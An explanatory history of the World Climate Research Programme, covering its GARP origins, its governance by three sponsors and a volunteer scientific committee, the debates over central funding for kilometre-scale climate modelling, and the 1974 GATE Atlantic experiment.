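# The World Climate Research Programme: setting an international research agenda without funding the research

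## How the World Climate Research Programme began and how it is run

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is an international programme that coordinates research on how the climate works, how far scientists can predict it, and how much human activity changes it. Three organisations sponsor it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the United Nations agency for weather and climate and represents the national weather services. The International Science Council (ISC), known as ICSU until July 2018, is a non-governmental federation of academies and scientific unions. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) is a semi-autonomous body for ocean science within UNESCO.

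The sponsors' contributions pay for meetings, planning and a small secretariat in Geneva, but not for research. National agencies pay for the ships, satellites, computers and salaries, and a committee of unpaid scientists recommends research priorities.

### The Global Atmospheric Research Programme

The WCRP took its form from the Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP), which WMO and ICSU launched in October 1967 to observe the whole atmosphere, improve weather forecasts and study climatic change. GARP grew out of Cold War diplomacy. Heymann (2025), in *Science diplomacy and politics*, traces its origins to early 1961, when Bruno Rossi, a physicist who advised President Kennedy's science adviser, asked the meteorologist Jule Charney how countries might cooperate on peaceful uses of space technology. Charney and Thomas Malone, then president of the American Meteorological Society, suggested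 a joint study of the world's weather. Kennedy called for cooperation on weather prediction in his speech to the UN General Assembly that September, and in December the Assembly asked WMO to work out how to organise and finance this cooperation.

Malone wanted academic scientists to have a strong influence on the programme. WMO could have run it alone, but WMO is an organisation of governments, and the weather services behind it exist mainly to issue forecasts. Malone therefore pressed American officials for another resolution. The Assembly adopted it in December 1962 and invited ICSU to develop research that would complement WMO's. Graham Sutton, who ran Britain's Met Office, disapproved, as he thought any such programme belonged to WMO alone.

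ICSU then argued at length about which of its many parts should do the planning. The committee it set up in November 1963 had seats for four scientific unions and five associations. Its chairman, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, despaired of it and wrote to a friend that the formal difficulties were "just unbelievable". He persuaded the committee to propose its own abolition, and by the end of 1964 a smaller group, whose members he had helped to pick, was replacing it. Reginald Sutcliffe, a British meteorologist, complained of "a few dynamicists chosen on an individual basis" who would press on with their own programmes while the rest of atmospheric science went without encouragement. His complaint is fair, and applies to any small expert committee that sets priorities for a whole field, but the group did plan the programme within three years.

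WMO and ICSU created a Joint Organizing Committee of twelve scientists to run GARP. Its Japanese member, 小倉 (Yoshimitsu Ogura), described the first session, held in Geneva in April 1968, in *GARP組織委員会第一回会合報告*. The report lists two Americans, two Soviets and one scientist each from Sweden, West Germany, France, Japan, India, Australia, Britain and Canada, with Bolin as chair. The committee sent its decisions to ICSU and WMO, and work began only on those they approved.

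In 1982 Robert White, an American meteorologist and administrator, called this committee an "institutional innovation" that its parent organizations had allowed to work with great independence, and he wanted the planners of later climate programmes to learn from it. The behaviour of former opponents is better evidence than praise from a supporter. In 1963 Warren Godson had insisted that his own association, not a special committee, should plan the programme. Yet when he represented ICSU at the joint committee's ninth session, he remarked that the cooperation with WMO "should provide a pattern for future collaboration", according to the GARP Joint Organizing Committee's *JOC-IX Report*. Godson was making opening remarks, which are usually polite, but John Mason, who had loudly opposed GARP in 1967 as director of the Met Office, went on to chair the WCRP's own committee from 1985 to 1988.

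### From weather to climate

GARP initially gave priority to weather. Climate gained prominence in 1971, when thirty scientists from 14 countries met in Stockholm for three weeks to study human influence on it. They concluded that people could alter the climate globally as well as locally, though nobody yet knew enough to describe how. GARP's committee took up the subject and held a conference in Stockholm on the physics and modelling of climate in July and August 1974, during GARP's Atlantic experiment. According to *The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) celebrates its 40th anniversary* (Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer, 2019), computer models had already proved useful in weather forecasting and now looked promising for climate. The conference aimed to give these models a theoretical foundation. It led to a proposal to WMO, ICSU and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) for a World Climate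 Programme.

Those three organisations met again in 1978 at Laxenburg, near Vienna, to plan a World Climate Conference. The organisers invited the participants, most of them scientists, commissioned review papers on the state of the science, and circulated the drafts for discussion and revision. The International Science Council regards this method as a model for later efforts. About 350 specialists from 53 countries came to Geneva in 1979. They confirmed that carbon dioxide in the air mattered for the climate in the long run and called for an international programme.

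WMO and ICSU set up a climate programme the same year. McBean, who chaired the WCRP's committee from 1988 to 1994, writes in *The First 2 Decades of WCRP and its Accomplishments* that the programme had four parts. WMO took on climate data and practical applications, UNEP took on the effects of climate on nature and society, and the research part became the WCRP, under WMO and ICSU jointly. GARP ended at about this time, in 1980 according to McBean and in 1982 according to Heymann.

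The WCRP set out to determine how far scientists can predict climate and how far people influence it. To judge whether a run of warm years is evidence of human influence, scientists need some idea of how the climate varies by itself. So the programme needed better observations, checks for real trends, models that could simulate the climate, and tests of how sensitive the climate is to natural and man-made disturbance.

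WCRP's *Agreement Between the World Meteorological Organization, the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1993), which replaced the original agreement of 1980, initially limits the programme to periods from several weeks to several decades and to regions of about 1,000 kilometres or more. The data and models of the time could not support much more, and planners cared most about those periods. McBean adds that the WCRP was never meant to cover all climate science, only the parts that need long, integrated work on a regional or global scale.

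### Who decides what

The founding agreement between WMO and ICSU took effect on 1 January 1980. The two sponsors appointed a Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) of 12 members, the same number as GARP's committee, and the members elected their own chair. Joseph Smagorinsky, the JSC's first chair, and Pierre Morel, the programme's first director, had both belonged to GARP's committee in 1968.

The IOC joined later, after its member states had concluded by the early 1990s that oceanographers and meteorologists needed to work together more closely (IOC, 2005). Its Assembly decided in 1991 that the IOC should become a full and equal partner, its Executive Council approved this in March 1992, and the three-way agreement took effect on 1 January 1993. The JSC grew to 18 members, six of them oceanographers.

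The 1993 agreement still governs the JSC, and WCRP (2022) has since added guidelines for the steering committees below it. Between them they leave the main decisions in these hands:

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | In a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the JSC | Each sponsor submits candidates | The three sponsors, by mutual agreement | The existing members stay for another year |
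| Budget for coordination | The JSC | The executive bodies of the three sponsors | The lowest approved figure stands, though a sponsor may add money of its own |
| Payments from the budget | The JSC, through its recommendations | WMO's Secretary-General | The Secretary-General interprets the financial rules after consulting the other sponsors |
| Director of the secretariat | The JSC's officers advise | The three sponsors, by consensus | The agreement has no tie-breaking rule |
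| Steering committees of WCRP activities | Each committee's co-chairs | The JSC | The JSC's decision stands |
| Research grants | The JSC recommends priorities | Each national agency | The agency's decision stands |

The sponsors can block the JSC's decisions on people and money. They mostly leave scientific content to it because they agreed to treat it as the main body for setting the programme's goals, on the loose condition that its guidance fits their own aims and interests. WMO has more day-to-day power than the other sponsors because it houses the programme's office, holds its account (the Joint Climate Research Fund) and appoints the staff paid from that fund. Any sponsor can end the agreement with two years' notice.

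The secretariat, officially called the Joint Planning Staff in 1993, had 7.6 full-time posts in 2005. Its staff help to draft plans, organise the sessions of the JSC and its working groups, follow up their decisions and pass messages between scientists and sponsors. The director answers to the JSC's chair for the science and to WMO's Secretary-General for money and administration.

JSC members serve four-year terms, which the sponsors can renew for two years at a time. WCRP's *Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) 2026* (2026) lists 16 members from 14 countries, with Tim Naish of New Zealand as chair. Nine of the 16 come from Africa, Latin America or Asian countries other than Japan, compared with one member, from India, on GARP's 1968 committee.

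### Core projects, working groups and time-limited initiatives

Bodies below the JSC do most of the WCRP's scientific planning, and they differ mainly in how long they last. A core project, which WCRP (2025) defines as a "perpetual" research community, has its own steering group, panels and programme of work. One example is the Global Energy and Water Exchanges project (GEWEX), which studies how water and energy move between land and atmosphere. An international project office, a small staff separate from the Geneva secretariat, generally supports a project of this size.

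A working group has the narrower job of studying one piece of work and reporting on it. The Working Group on Sea Ice and Climate ran from 1985 to 1992. That year, the WCRP created a larger Arctic Climate System Study, which later became part of the core project on ice and snow.

Lighthouse Activities, such as the Global Precipitation Experiment, have a limited life and aim at quick progress on the programme's strategic priorities. The JSC met in mid-2021 to approve and plan the new Lighthouse Activities and two new core projects (CORDEX, *The 42nd Session of the WCRP Joint Scientific Committee (JSC-42)*, 2021). By April 2026 there were six Lighthouse Activities and six core projects.

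The idea of a perpetual core project is recent, though. The sponsors named three core projects in the 1993 agreement. Two of them, on the tropical ocean and on ocean circulation, had planned lifetimes and finished long ago, and only GEWEX is still running. In May 2025, according to WCRP, the JSC asked for a plan to review every core project every five years, with outside assessors.

### From an idea to funded research

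GEWEX also shows how an idea can move from a group of scientists to a national budget. In the 1980s climate models handled the water cycle badly, and nobody could confidently predict how more carbon dioxide would affect it. A study group began formal planning in 1987 for a global experiment on energy and water, and the project started in 1990. (These dates come from McBean, who was on the JSC at the time. Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer say GEWEX was created in 1982, which may refer to earlier discussions.) With the JSC's support, GEWEX became a core project.

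At that point GEWEX had priorities but no research money, and scientists who wanted to work on them had to apply to their own national agencies. Sommeria, who had worked at WMO in Geneva, and Touzé-Peiffer argue that GEWEX gave these scientists a strong case, since each proposal now belonged to a worldwide effort with long-term objectives. In the United States, funding also depended on the federal budget. The National Research Council's *Comments on Catalyzing U.S. World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) Activities* (2001) advised the agencies involved in WCRP projects to make sure that the White House budget office and the relevant committees of Congress knew about the projects and the money they required. Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer do not count the grants that GEWEX helped to win, so it is harder to tell how often the argument worked.

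Sometimes a core project looks for work that national funders would probably miss, whereas the GEWEX argument depends on those funders paying once they hear a good enough reason. When CLIVAR, the core project on the ocean's role in climate, chose two new research topics for launch in July 2026, one of its criteria was novelty that would be "unlikely to receive support through national funding alone".

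The JSC sets the programme's objectives, creates working groups within its budget and approves the plans of core projects. A recommendation from any WCRP group has no standing until the JSC accepts it. In April 2026 the JSC approved nominations from several projects but postponed a decision on two new members for GEWEX because it saw too little representation of the Global South (WCRP, 2026). It can only make recommendations to bodies outside the programme, and cannot order an agency to fund an experiment, a laboratory to run a model or a country to send a ship. Even the JSC's own planning depends on outside support. At the April 2026 session it approved a workshop to write the next strategic plan, on condition that someone raised the funds or offered help in kind.

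### Why the members are unpaid, and why there are three sponsors

The Joint Climate Research Fund can pay for committee members' travel and subsistence, but their salaries come from the universities, weather services and laboratories that employ them. Cost must be part of the reason, since the fund supports fewer than eight posts and could hardly employ the steering committees of a dozen activities. Independence is probably another reason, because scientists whose salaries come from elsewhere risk little by telling a sponsor that a project it favours is weak.

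Volunteers also benefit from the work. People who help to write an international plan can later cite it in their own grant applications, which is roughly what Sutcliffe worried about in 1964. The WCRP's rules now partly address his concern. Steering committees must advertise their vacancies widely, at least a third of members should live outside high-income countries, and members normally rotate off after eight years unless they become chairs. At its April 2026 session, the JSC decided that its revised guidelines would also require members to declare conflicts of interest. These rules do not make up for a shortage of volunteers. Participants at the session acknowledged that the scientific community's contribution depends largely on voluntary effort and outside funding, and that the programme needs to keep its volunteers.

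In the 1960s, Sutton held that WMO could manage alone, which would certainly have been simpler. ICSU brought in people whom WMO did not represent, through its academies and disciplinary unions. The IOC brought in oceanographers and governments interested in observing the sea. The IOC has pointed out that the first JSC meeting with its own appointees was also the first to consider the proposal for CLIVAR. The timing may suggest that the IOC had some influence, but its secretariat helped to write that account for the IOC's own Assembly, and the WCRP had been running a large tropical ocean project since 1985, well before the IOC joined. WMO supplies what a federation of academies would struggle to provide: an office, audited accounts and direct contact with the weather services. The drawback of having three sponsors is that all of them must agree on every new member of the JSC, and the most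 reluctant sets the level of the shared budget.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1961 | The UN General Assembly asks WMO to plan international atmospheric research |
| December 1962 | The Assembly invites ICSU to take part |
| October 1967 | WMO and ICSU launch GARP |
| July–August 1974 | GARP's committee holds its climate conference in Stockholm |
| 1979 | The World Climate Conference meets in Geneva; WMO and ICSU set up the World Climate Programme |
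| 1 January 1980 | The WMO–ICSU agreement on the WCRP takes effect, with a JSC of 12 members |
| 1 January 1993 | The IOC becomes a sponsor and the JSC grows to 18 members |
| July 2018 | ICSU becomes the ISC |
| Mid-2021 | The JSC meets to approve the Lighthouse Activities and two new core projects |
| April 2026 | The JSC, at its 47th session, discusses priorities for the period after 2028 |

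## Three views of what a body without research money can do

Climate scientists disagree about how much the WCRP can achieve while national agencies hold the research money. Some think it is enough for the WCRP to bring scientists together to agree on plans and standards. Others want a central budget or a shared laboratory for the hardest problems. Still others worry that common plans already have too much influence on what scientists study.

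Some people hold more than one of these views. Julia Slingo, a former chief scientist of the Met Office, chaired the 2018 review that praised the WCRP for achieving so much with so little money. Yet she signed calls for much larger international modelling efforts in 2010, 2022 and 2024. Ludovic Touzé-Peiffer co-wrote the 2019 article on how GEWEX helped scientists win grants and, a year later, a critical history of the WCRP's model comparisons. So the disagreement may be partly about which tasks convening suits, rather than whether it works.

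### Convening is enough

Slingo, New and colleagues (2018), in *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)*, stress that the WCRP works only if scientists commit to its plans and benefit from doing so. The seven-member panel found that scientists still took part in large numbers, with about 3,000 involved in SPARC, the core project on the stratosphere and its role in climate. Their participation is a rough test of the programme's value, since busy people can leave an activity that wastes their time.

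A shared plan can also bring in national money, as the defenders of GEWEX argued. The panel noted that some funding agencies recognise the core projects by name, so scrapping them might put grants at risk. It called the "gearing" of national investment "impressive", meaning the use of a small sum to direct a much larger one. In *Review of the World Climate Research Programme*, Slingo (2019) expected the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, to draw on more than US$4 billion of nationally funded research. The WCRP did not cause all of that spending, though, and agencies might have paid for much of the work anyway.

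Common standards let scientists combine results that would otherwise be hard to compare. In the 1980s a few groups ran small, separate comparisons of their climate models. The JSC called for a systematic comparison, which needed expensive computing, and persuaded the US Department of Energy to provide it at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. From 1990 each group simulated the same decade with the same sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide, and delivered its output in the same format. Any disagreement between models therefore came from the models, not the inputs. By 1995, 31 groups had joined, almost everyone in the field. This account comes from Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, who criticize what came later and so had little reason to flatter the JSC.

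The panel also looked for achievements that could not have happened without the WCRP. Its examples included the World Ocean Circulation Experiment, GEWEX's global datasets and the archive of climate model results on which the IPCC relies. Much of its evidence came from self-assessments and from interviews with the programme's leaders, sponsors and partners. They know the programme's work, but they are not neutral judges of what would have happened without it.

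Even the panel thought the WCRP needed more income. It called the shrinking support for the secretariat "untenable" and asked the sponsors for more money to coordinate research. It wanted the WCRP to persuade other funders to pay for the research itself.

Some of the panel's findings raise doubts about this view. It found that the WCRP was struggling to set priorities and end less important activities. It also heard that the development of new climate models had suffered while modellers concentrated on simulations for the IPCC. Slingo wrote in 2019 that it was still hard to interest research funders in model development, a problem that supporters of a central facility want to solve.

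### Hard problems need a central budget

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculates how air, water and heat move between the cells. In 2010 a typical atmospheric cell was about 150 km wide. Storm clouds are far smaller, so modellers estimate their combined effect with simplified formulas, which they adjust to fit observations. A model with cells about 1 km wide could calculate large storm systems more directly.

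The call for a central facility dates from the 2008 World Modelling Summit, held at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in England. Shukla, Kinter and colleagues (2010) later described how much more computing power modellers wanted. The European Centre could produce a ten-day forecast in about 20 minutes with 20-km grid cells. To simulate a century of climate every month with 4-km cells and an equally demanding ocean model, it would have needed a computer about a thousand times faster.

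Shukla and colleagues argued that national budgets could not close this gap. No modelling centre had acquired both the computer and enough scientists to build the model. Governments would soon buy much faster machines, but physicists, biologists and astronomers would want to use them too. Climate modellers would get a small share of the computing time, on machines that might not suit their work.

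One proposal was to create at least three international facilities for climate research, enough to keep some competition between them. Each would cost about $1 billion over five years for staff and computers, and countries would contribute in proportion to their GDP. National centres would also get more money, because they would still have to provide predictions for their own countries.

Palmer and Stevens (2019), in *The scientific challenge of understanding and estimating climate change*, place some of the blame on scientists. They accept that greenhouse gases are warming the world, which they say is known mainly from physical reasoning and simple models, but they criticize how leading models represent regional climate. In some regions, the rainfall errors of three leading models were more than 20 times as large as the changes the models predicted. Scientists had played down such faults,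 partly because some influential people used any doubt about the science to question all of it. Science funders therefore did not know how serious the faults were, and an agency that believes its models are nearly good enough has little reason to pay for more than small improvements.

Palmer and Stevens wanted a multinational project with "the urgency of the space race". They conceded that no theory can predict the benefit of finer models, and that the only way to find out is to build them. Funders would therefore have to commit the money before anyone knew the benefit.

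The usual comparison is with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Palmer and Stevens (2021), in *‘A CERN for climate change’*, recall that particle accelerators were national projects in the early 1950s, until physicists needed machines that no single country could build. Scientific American's *An International Institute Will Help Us Manage Climate Change* similarly proposes a federated institute with hubs in several countries. The comparison is imperfect because each country can make some progress on climate modelling by itself. A climate model gives results at any resolution, whereas half an accelerator is useless.

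By 2022 the argument had turned to whether kilometre-scale models were worth the money. Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, thought two papers in *Nature Climate Change* had oversold them. Slingo, who had led one of the papers, *Ambitious partnership needed for reliable climate prediction*, replied with seven of her co-authors in *Overselling k-scale?* (Bates, Bauer and colleagues, 2022). They dismissed the prospect of another round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments and share the output, writing that after six rounds "a seventh phase based on similar models won't help". They estimated that, with access to the hardware, an extra €100 million a year for staff could deliver kilometre-scale projections from several models by 2030.

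Schmidt wanted a demonstration first, such as doubling the carbon dioxide in a kilometre-scale model to see whether extreme weather changed in a clearly different way than in coarser models. New satellite instruments have to go through several such trials before launch. He also pointed out that his institute's model had simulated more than 50,000 years for CMIP's sixth phase, a total that kilometre-scale models would not match for decades. Slingo replied that British regional simulations already showed big differences in extremes between kilometre-scale and 12-km models. Schmidt thought the same results showed a substantial difference only for winter rain and snow.

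His request seems reasonable given the sums involved, but it is hard to meet. Tim Palmer says in *A "CERN" for Climate Change* (Castonguay 2024) that climate scientists need the largest computers to themselves for such a demonstration, but currently have to share them with many other fields. Bates and colleagues calculated that Frontier, a US government computer, could simulate 800 years with 1.25-km cells if it did nothing else for a year. So countries can now build a big enough computer, and the remaining obstacle is that none has given one over to climate research for long enough.

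*Earth Virtualization Engines (EVE)* (Stevens, Adami and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed recent plan. It proposes a network of three to five centres, either under an international treaty or as self-governing bodies coordinated by existing intergovernmental organisations. Each centre would need about 50 megawatts of power. The centres would produce regularly updated projections as a public service, which Stevens and colleagues think would help to correct the short-term focus of academic careers. They expect some of the same technology to appear without the network, but more slowly and only for those who can afford it.

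In 2019 Palmer suggested a much lower cost than the 2010 proposal did, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *A CERN for Climate Change*.

| Year | Source | Proposal | Estimated cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Shukla and colleagues | At least three international facilities | About $1 billion each over five years | Staff and computers |
| 2019 | Palmer, in Max Planck Institute for Meteorology | An international modelling initiative | Perhaps $100 million a year | No breakdown |
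| 2022 | Bates and colleagues | Kilometre-scale projections from several models | About €100 million a year | Additional staff, given access to hardware |
| 2024 | Stevens and colleagues | Three to five centres | About €300 million a year each | Staff, running costs and hardware, in roughly equal parts |

The 2024 plan would therefore cost between €900 million and €1.5 billion a year. In November 2024 Palmer still named funding as the biggest issue and called the matter "a political problem rather than a scientific problem". If he is right, supporters of a central budget face the same difficulty they see in the WCRP, because they too have to persuade governments to pay.

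The WCRP's own modelling community gave a mixed reply. At an online workshop in March 2022, Palmer urged participants to think on the scale of a particle collider or a space telescope. Ruby Leung, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, saw promise in very fine models, but said that even those with 3-km cells did not realistically simulate how large storm systems organise. The workshop's report, WCRP (2023), recommends that no single approach, whether CMIP's models or kilometre-scale ones, should dominate the available resources. It favours many kinds of model, each suited to different questions.

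They did accept part of the case for something more permanent. They complained of duplicated effort and pointed out that when the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015, modellers had not yet explored ways to limit warming to 1.5°C. They urged the WCRP's governing bodies or the UN climate convention to launch a World Climate Operational Modeling Programme, which would develop standard methods for advising governments.

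The same workshop also contributed to the plan for Earth Virtualization Engines, according to EVE (2023). Piers Forster, one of the report's editors, signed the 2024 proposal. So convening scientists at least helped them design a facility, even though the WCRP could not pay for one.

### Common agendas bind too tightly

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues think a committee without money can still do a lot of harm. Their example is CMIP, the activity that the WCRP's defenders praise most. They argue that CMIP has centred climate research on one tool, the most comprehensive kind of global model, at the expense of simpler ones. Ecologists, biologists and economists also study complex systems, but they use models of many sizes.

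They argue that open data contributed to this. Once CMIP's output was free to download, many more people joined the field, and thousands of scientists could study the results without knowing how the models worked. They tended to treat the models as black boxes, and their findings gave model builders little help in improving the models. This widened the gap between those who build models and those who use them.

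Modelling centres are also under pressure to finish their simulations on time, because the IPCC relies on CMIP for its reports. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues write that CMIP's fifth phase took so much computing and staff time that it "blocked other research in modeling centers". Participation is voluntary, but a laboratory that stays out will be missing from the main comparison of climate models, and its funders may well ask why.

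Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues criticise CMIP for a different reason than Palmer and Stevens do. Palmer and Stevens want scientists to concentrate on a better kind of model, while Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues object to the concentration itself, which a central facility could make worse. In the 2022 exchange, Bjorn Stevens told Schmidt that his institute's experts on cloud physics would be "much better engaged" on kilometre-scale models. He may be right, but a large facility could draw talent away from other work.

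A shared research agenda can also become less binding. When modellers designed CMIP's sixth phase, they wanted more independence from the IPCC and made the simulations of future emissions scenarios voluntary. The people who had felt the pressure of the fifth phase could change the rules, which is harder in an organisation with a treaty and a permanent staff.

### What would settle the disagreement

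The hardest question to settle is whether the large programmes would have happened without the WCRP. National budget records are the best evidence available. If countries changed the timing, place or size of their spending to fit an international plan, convening made a difference. If they had already approved the same ships and satellites and only attached the WCRP's name to them, agencies were funding what they already wanted, as supporters of a central budget suspect. The JSC appears to have changed an agency's plans in the case of the Livermore computers, but the Department of Energy may have had its own reasons.

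A programme can also succeed without leaving lasting instruments or archives. Convening looks sufficient if national agencies take these over when research grants end. The case for central money is stronger if the instruments fall into disrepair, or if one country's withdrawal can break a whole network. However, a project that survives with the same agenda after the important questions have changed would be evidence for the critics of common agendas.

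A shared protocol has helped if modellers use the comparison to find and correct an error that no laboratory could have spotted alone. If the common simulations take up more and more time while the same errors persist, there are two possible explanations. The simulations may be taking time away from improving the models, as Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues fear, or this type of model may have reached its limits, as Palmer and Stevens believe. Schmidt's proposed test would help to decide between these explanations. A clear difference in the kilometre-scale results would favour Palmer and Stevens, while the absence of one would make the argument for an expensive facility much weaker.

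The existing evidence is least favourable to the WCRP on whether volunteers can choose between projects and stop some of them. Reviewers asked it in 2009 to set clear priorities, and the 2018 panel found that it still lacked them. The 2018 review did find core projects closing panels that had finished their work, but it would be more impressive if the JSC closed an activity whose members wanted to continue, and their time and money went to something more important. Repeated failure to do this would support the critics who think common agendas protect established work. It would also strengthen the case for a central budget, whose managers could at least withdraw funding, although closing a laboratory might be no easier for them than closing a committee is for the JSC.

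The most useful evidence on how little money is enough would come from years when coordination funds changed and research budgets did not. If a cut ended comparisons or field campaigns that scientists still wanted, the small sum was important. If research carried on much as before, the WCRP mattered less than its defenders think. If an increase let the WCRP pay for all the meetings and staff it wanted and model development still lagged, the shortage would be in research money, and Shukla and colleagues would have the better argument.

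## The Atlantic and global weather experiments of 1974 and 1979

In the summer of 1974, ten countries sent 39 ships and 13 research aircraft to the tropical Atlantic for the GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment (GATE), still the largest field campaign in the history of atmospheric science. In December 1978, GARP began a year-long experiment covering the whole globe. Governments supplied the ships, aircraft and satellites for both experiments, since GARP's committee owned none. This suggests that convening worked, but some governments had their own reasons for contributing, so the size of the fleet does not prove that the common plan brought it together.

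### The scientific question behind GATE

Like later climate models, the weather models of the 1960s relied on simplified formulas for the effect of storm clouds. This mattered most over the tropical oceans, where tall clouds carry large amounts of heat and moisture into the upper atmosphere and gather in clusters hundreds of kilometres across. Large weather systems affect where the clusters form, and heat from the clusters affects the large systems. Modellers had too few measurements of these processes to choose good formulas. *Celebrating 50 Years since GATE* (Jenney, Houze and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ed Zipser, an American meteorologist, recalled this as the "little problem with the tropics". The problem caused large errors in forecasts for the whole globe.

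The planners sorted tropical weather by size. The largest systems measured 1,000 to 10,000 km, cloud clusters 100 to 1,000 km, the structures inside a cluster 10 to 100 km, and single clouds 1 to 10 km. To learn how systems of different sizes affected one another, scientists had to observe all of them at the same time, which required many ships.

### Why GATE moved from the Pacific

The planners originally wanted to hold the experiment in the Pacific. In August 1966 a group of American scientists chose the Marshall Islands as their preferred base, and a GARP conference in Stockholm agreed the following year. The planners wanted open ocean with frequent storms and, if possible, no monsoon to complicate the results. In March 1970, however, a planning conference in Brussels recommended the Atlantic. The only reason given in its report was that too few countries were likely to back the Pacific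 plan in time for 1974.

Zhang, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Relocation of GATE from the Pacific to the Atlantic*, found a fuller explanation in Jule Charney's archive. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had told the National Research Council that the experiment could not use the Marshall Islands to support its ships or aircraft. Without bases nearby, cost and travel times might have been prohibitive, and Dakar in Senegal became the more practical choice. Japan then withdrew from GATE and proposed its own experiment in the East China Sea.

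Scientists designed the experiment, but one country's military ruled out their preferred site. The new site did not meet the planners' condition about monsoons, because the African monsoon affects the winds there. Zhang and colleagues think this did no harm. Anyone who relied on the conference report would have thought that other countries had simply lost interest.

### The ships and aircraft

The ships formed nested arrays. Those spread across the Atlantic observed the largest systems. Off West Africa, two nested hexagons of ships observed the cloud clusters, and in the last three weeks a small triangle of ships inside the inner hexagon observed the clusters' finer structure. Radars and aircraft observed the smallest clouds.

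The hexagons were centred at 8.5°N and 23.5°W, as far from the African coast as the range of the aircraft allowed. The planners had argued at length over differences as small as half a degree of latitude, because the belt of tropical storms is narrow and moves. The average track of the storm clusters did run through the inner array.

Kuettner and Parker (1976), in *GATE*, list every ship and aircraft. Both men belonged to the international group that managed the experiment.

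| Country | Ships | Ships present full time | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| United States | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| France | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| West Germany | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Brazil | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| East Germany | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 25 | 13 |

Some 50 more countries in Africa and South America made extra observations from land, according to McBean.

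The Soviet Union and the United States supplied more than half of the ships and all but two of the aircraft. Both had already run their own tropical expeditions. American scientists led one near Barbados in 1969, and Soviet ships spent the summer of 1972 in the tropical Atlantic. Without GARP, the two countries would probably have kept running separate expeditions. But their fleets complemented each other, since the Soviet Union had the ships that could stay all summer and the United States had the aircraft.

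### How the Dakar operation worked

The participating countries and Senegal built a control centre at Dakar's airport. An international management group under WMO directed the experiment, while each country's national coordinator remained responsible for its ships, aircraft and crews. This arrangement probably helped during the Cold War, because no government had to hand its crews over to a rival.

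Each day a Mission Selection Team chose the flights about 12 hours ahead, after hearing from forecasters, scientists and the people in charge of ships and aircraft. Joachim Kuettner, for the United States, chaired the team, and Yuri Tarbaev, a Soviet scientist, was his deputy. During a flight, a scientist on the lead aircraft could change the plan by radio. On 5 September six aircraft surrounded a double cloud cluster using radar pictures that a Canadian ship was sending to Dakar.

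Before the experiment, GARP's committee, a separate board for the tropical experiment and the management group had agreed roughly how to divide the flights:

| Purpose | Agreed share of flights | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud clusters and their links with larger systems | 60% | 57% |
| The lowest layer of the atmosphere | 20% | 18% |
| Radiation | 15% | 21% |
| Oceanography | 5% | 4% |

The committee owned none of the aircraft, yet the flights stayed close to the plan, which is fairly direct evidence of influence. But the countries may have agreed to these shares because the shares already suited them.

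The team had to change other plans too. It had hoped to follow a cluster through its whole life with relays of aircraft, but clusters grew by about 10,000 square kilometres an hour and usually lasted less than a day, so crews who needed rest could not keep up. At first the team scheduled every aircraft that was ready to fly, so it missed several opportunities. Later it arranged to always have two aircraft available with each of the most important sets of instruments. After the first three weeks, the managers moved ships with reliable radar closer to the hexagons and accepted thinner coverage elsewhere in the Atlantic.

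Kuettner and Parker estimated that the experiment obtained at least 80% of the observations needed for its main aims. They also thought the countries had worked together more smoothly than scientists do in most national projects. They were judging their own work, but they were open about what failed.

### What GATE found

The planners had not expected large, organised storm complexes to matter much over the ocean. The ships' radars showed that these complexes, now called mesoscale convective systems, produced a large share of the rain. About 40% of the rain in the area fell as broad, steady rain instead of intense showers. The clouds that produce this steady rain warm the upper atmosphere more than scientists had thought, and melting and evaporation cool the air below. The theories behind the models' formulas assumed separate clouds and did not fit these results.

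Measurements from the aircraft showed that rising and sinking air currents were 2.5 to 3 times weaker in ocean storms than in storms over land. GATE also gave scientists a much better description of the waves in the wind that travel west from Africa, some of which develop into hurricanes.

Jenney and colleagues count 338 papers from GATE in its first 15 years, compared with 210 from a similar experiment in the Pacific in 1992–93. The comparison favours GATE, because an older database had only 95 GATE papers and Jenney and colleagues appear to have searched for more, but not for more from the other experiments. On the other hand, their total leaves out 104 Soviet articles in Russian. The number of papers is also a poor measure of the common plan. It matters more that many of the studies combined data from different instruments, and sometimes from different countries.

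### The World Weather Watch

GATE also relied on the World Weather Watch, the WMO system through which national weather services make observations and share them over common communication links. This was one of the weakest parts of the experiment. Some planned stations in Africa and South America did not work, although the planners had set their priorities more than three years earlier. On average, only 36% of the planned data from land stations arrived in time for immediate use. The managers had expected trouble and arranged for stations to mail their paper tapes, which raised the share received to about 50%.

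Even so, coverage was much better than before. The project page of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) reports that the network for measuring the upper air over land nearly tripled from 1973. But the planners seem to have found it easier to direct visiting ships than to keep permanent weather stations running. A ship had its own crew and equipment and only had to work for one summer, whereas a station depended on its national weather service and local telecommunications.

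### A year of global observations

The First GARP Global Experiment (FGGE), also called the Global Weather Experiment, ran from December 1978 to November 1979. More than 140 countries took part, according to the International Science Council. Its planners wanted a complete record of the world's atmosphere for one year, partly to help them design a better permanent observing system.

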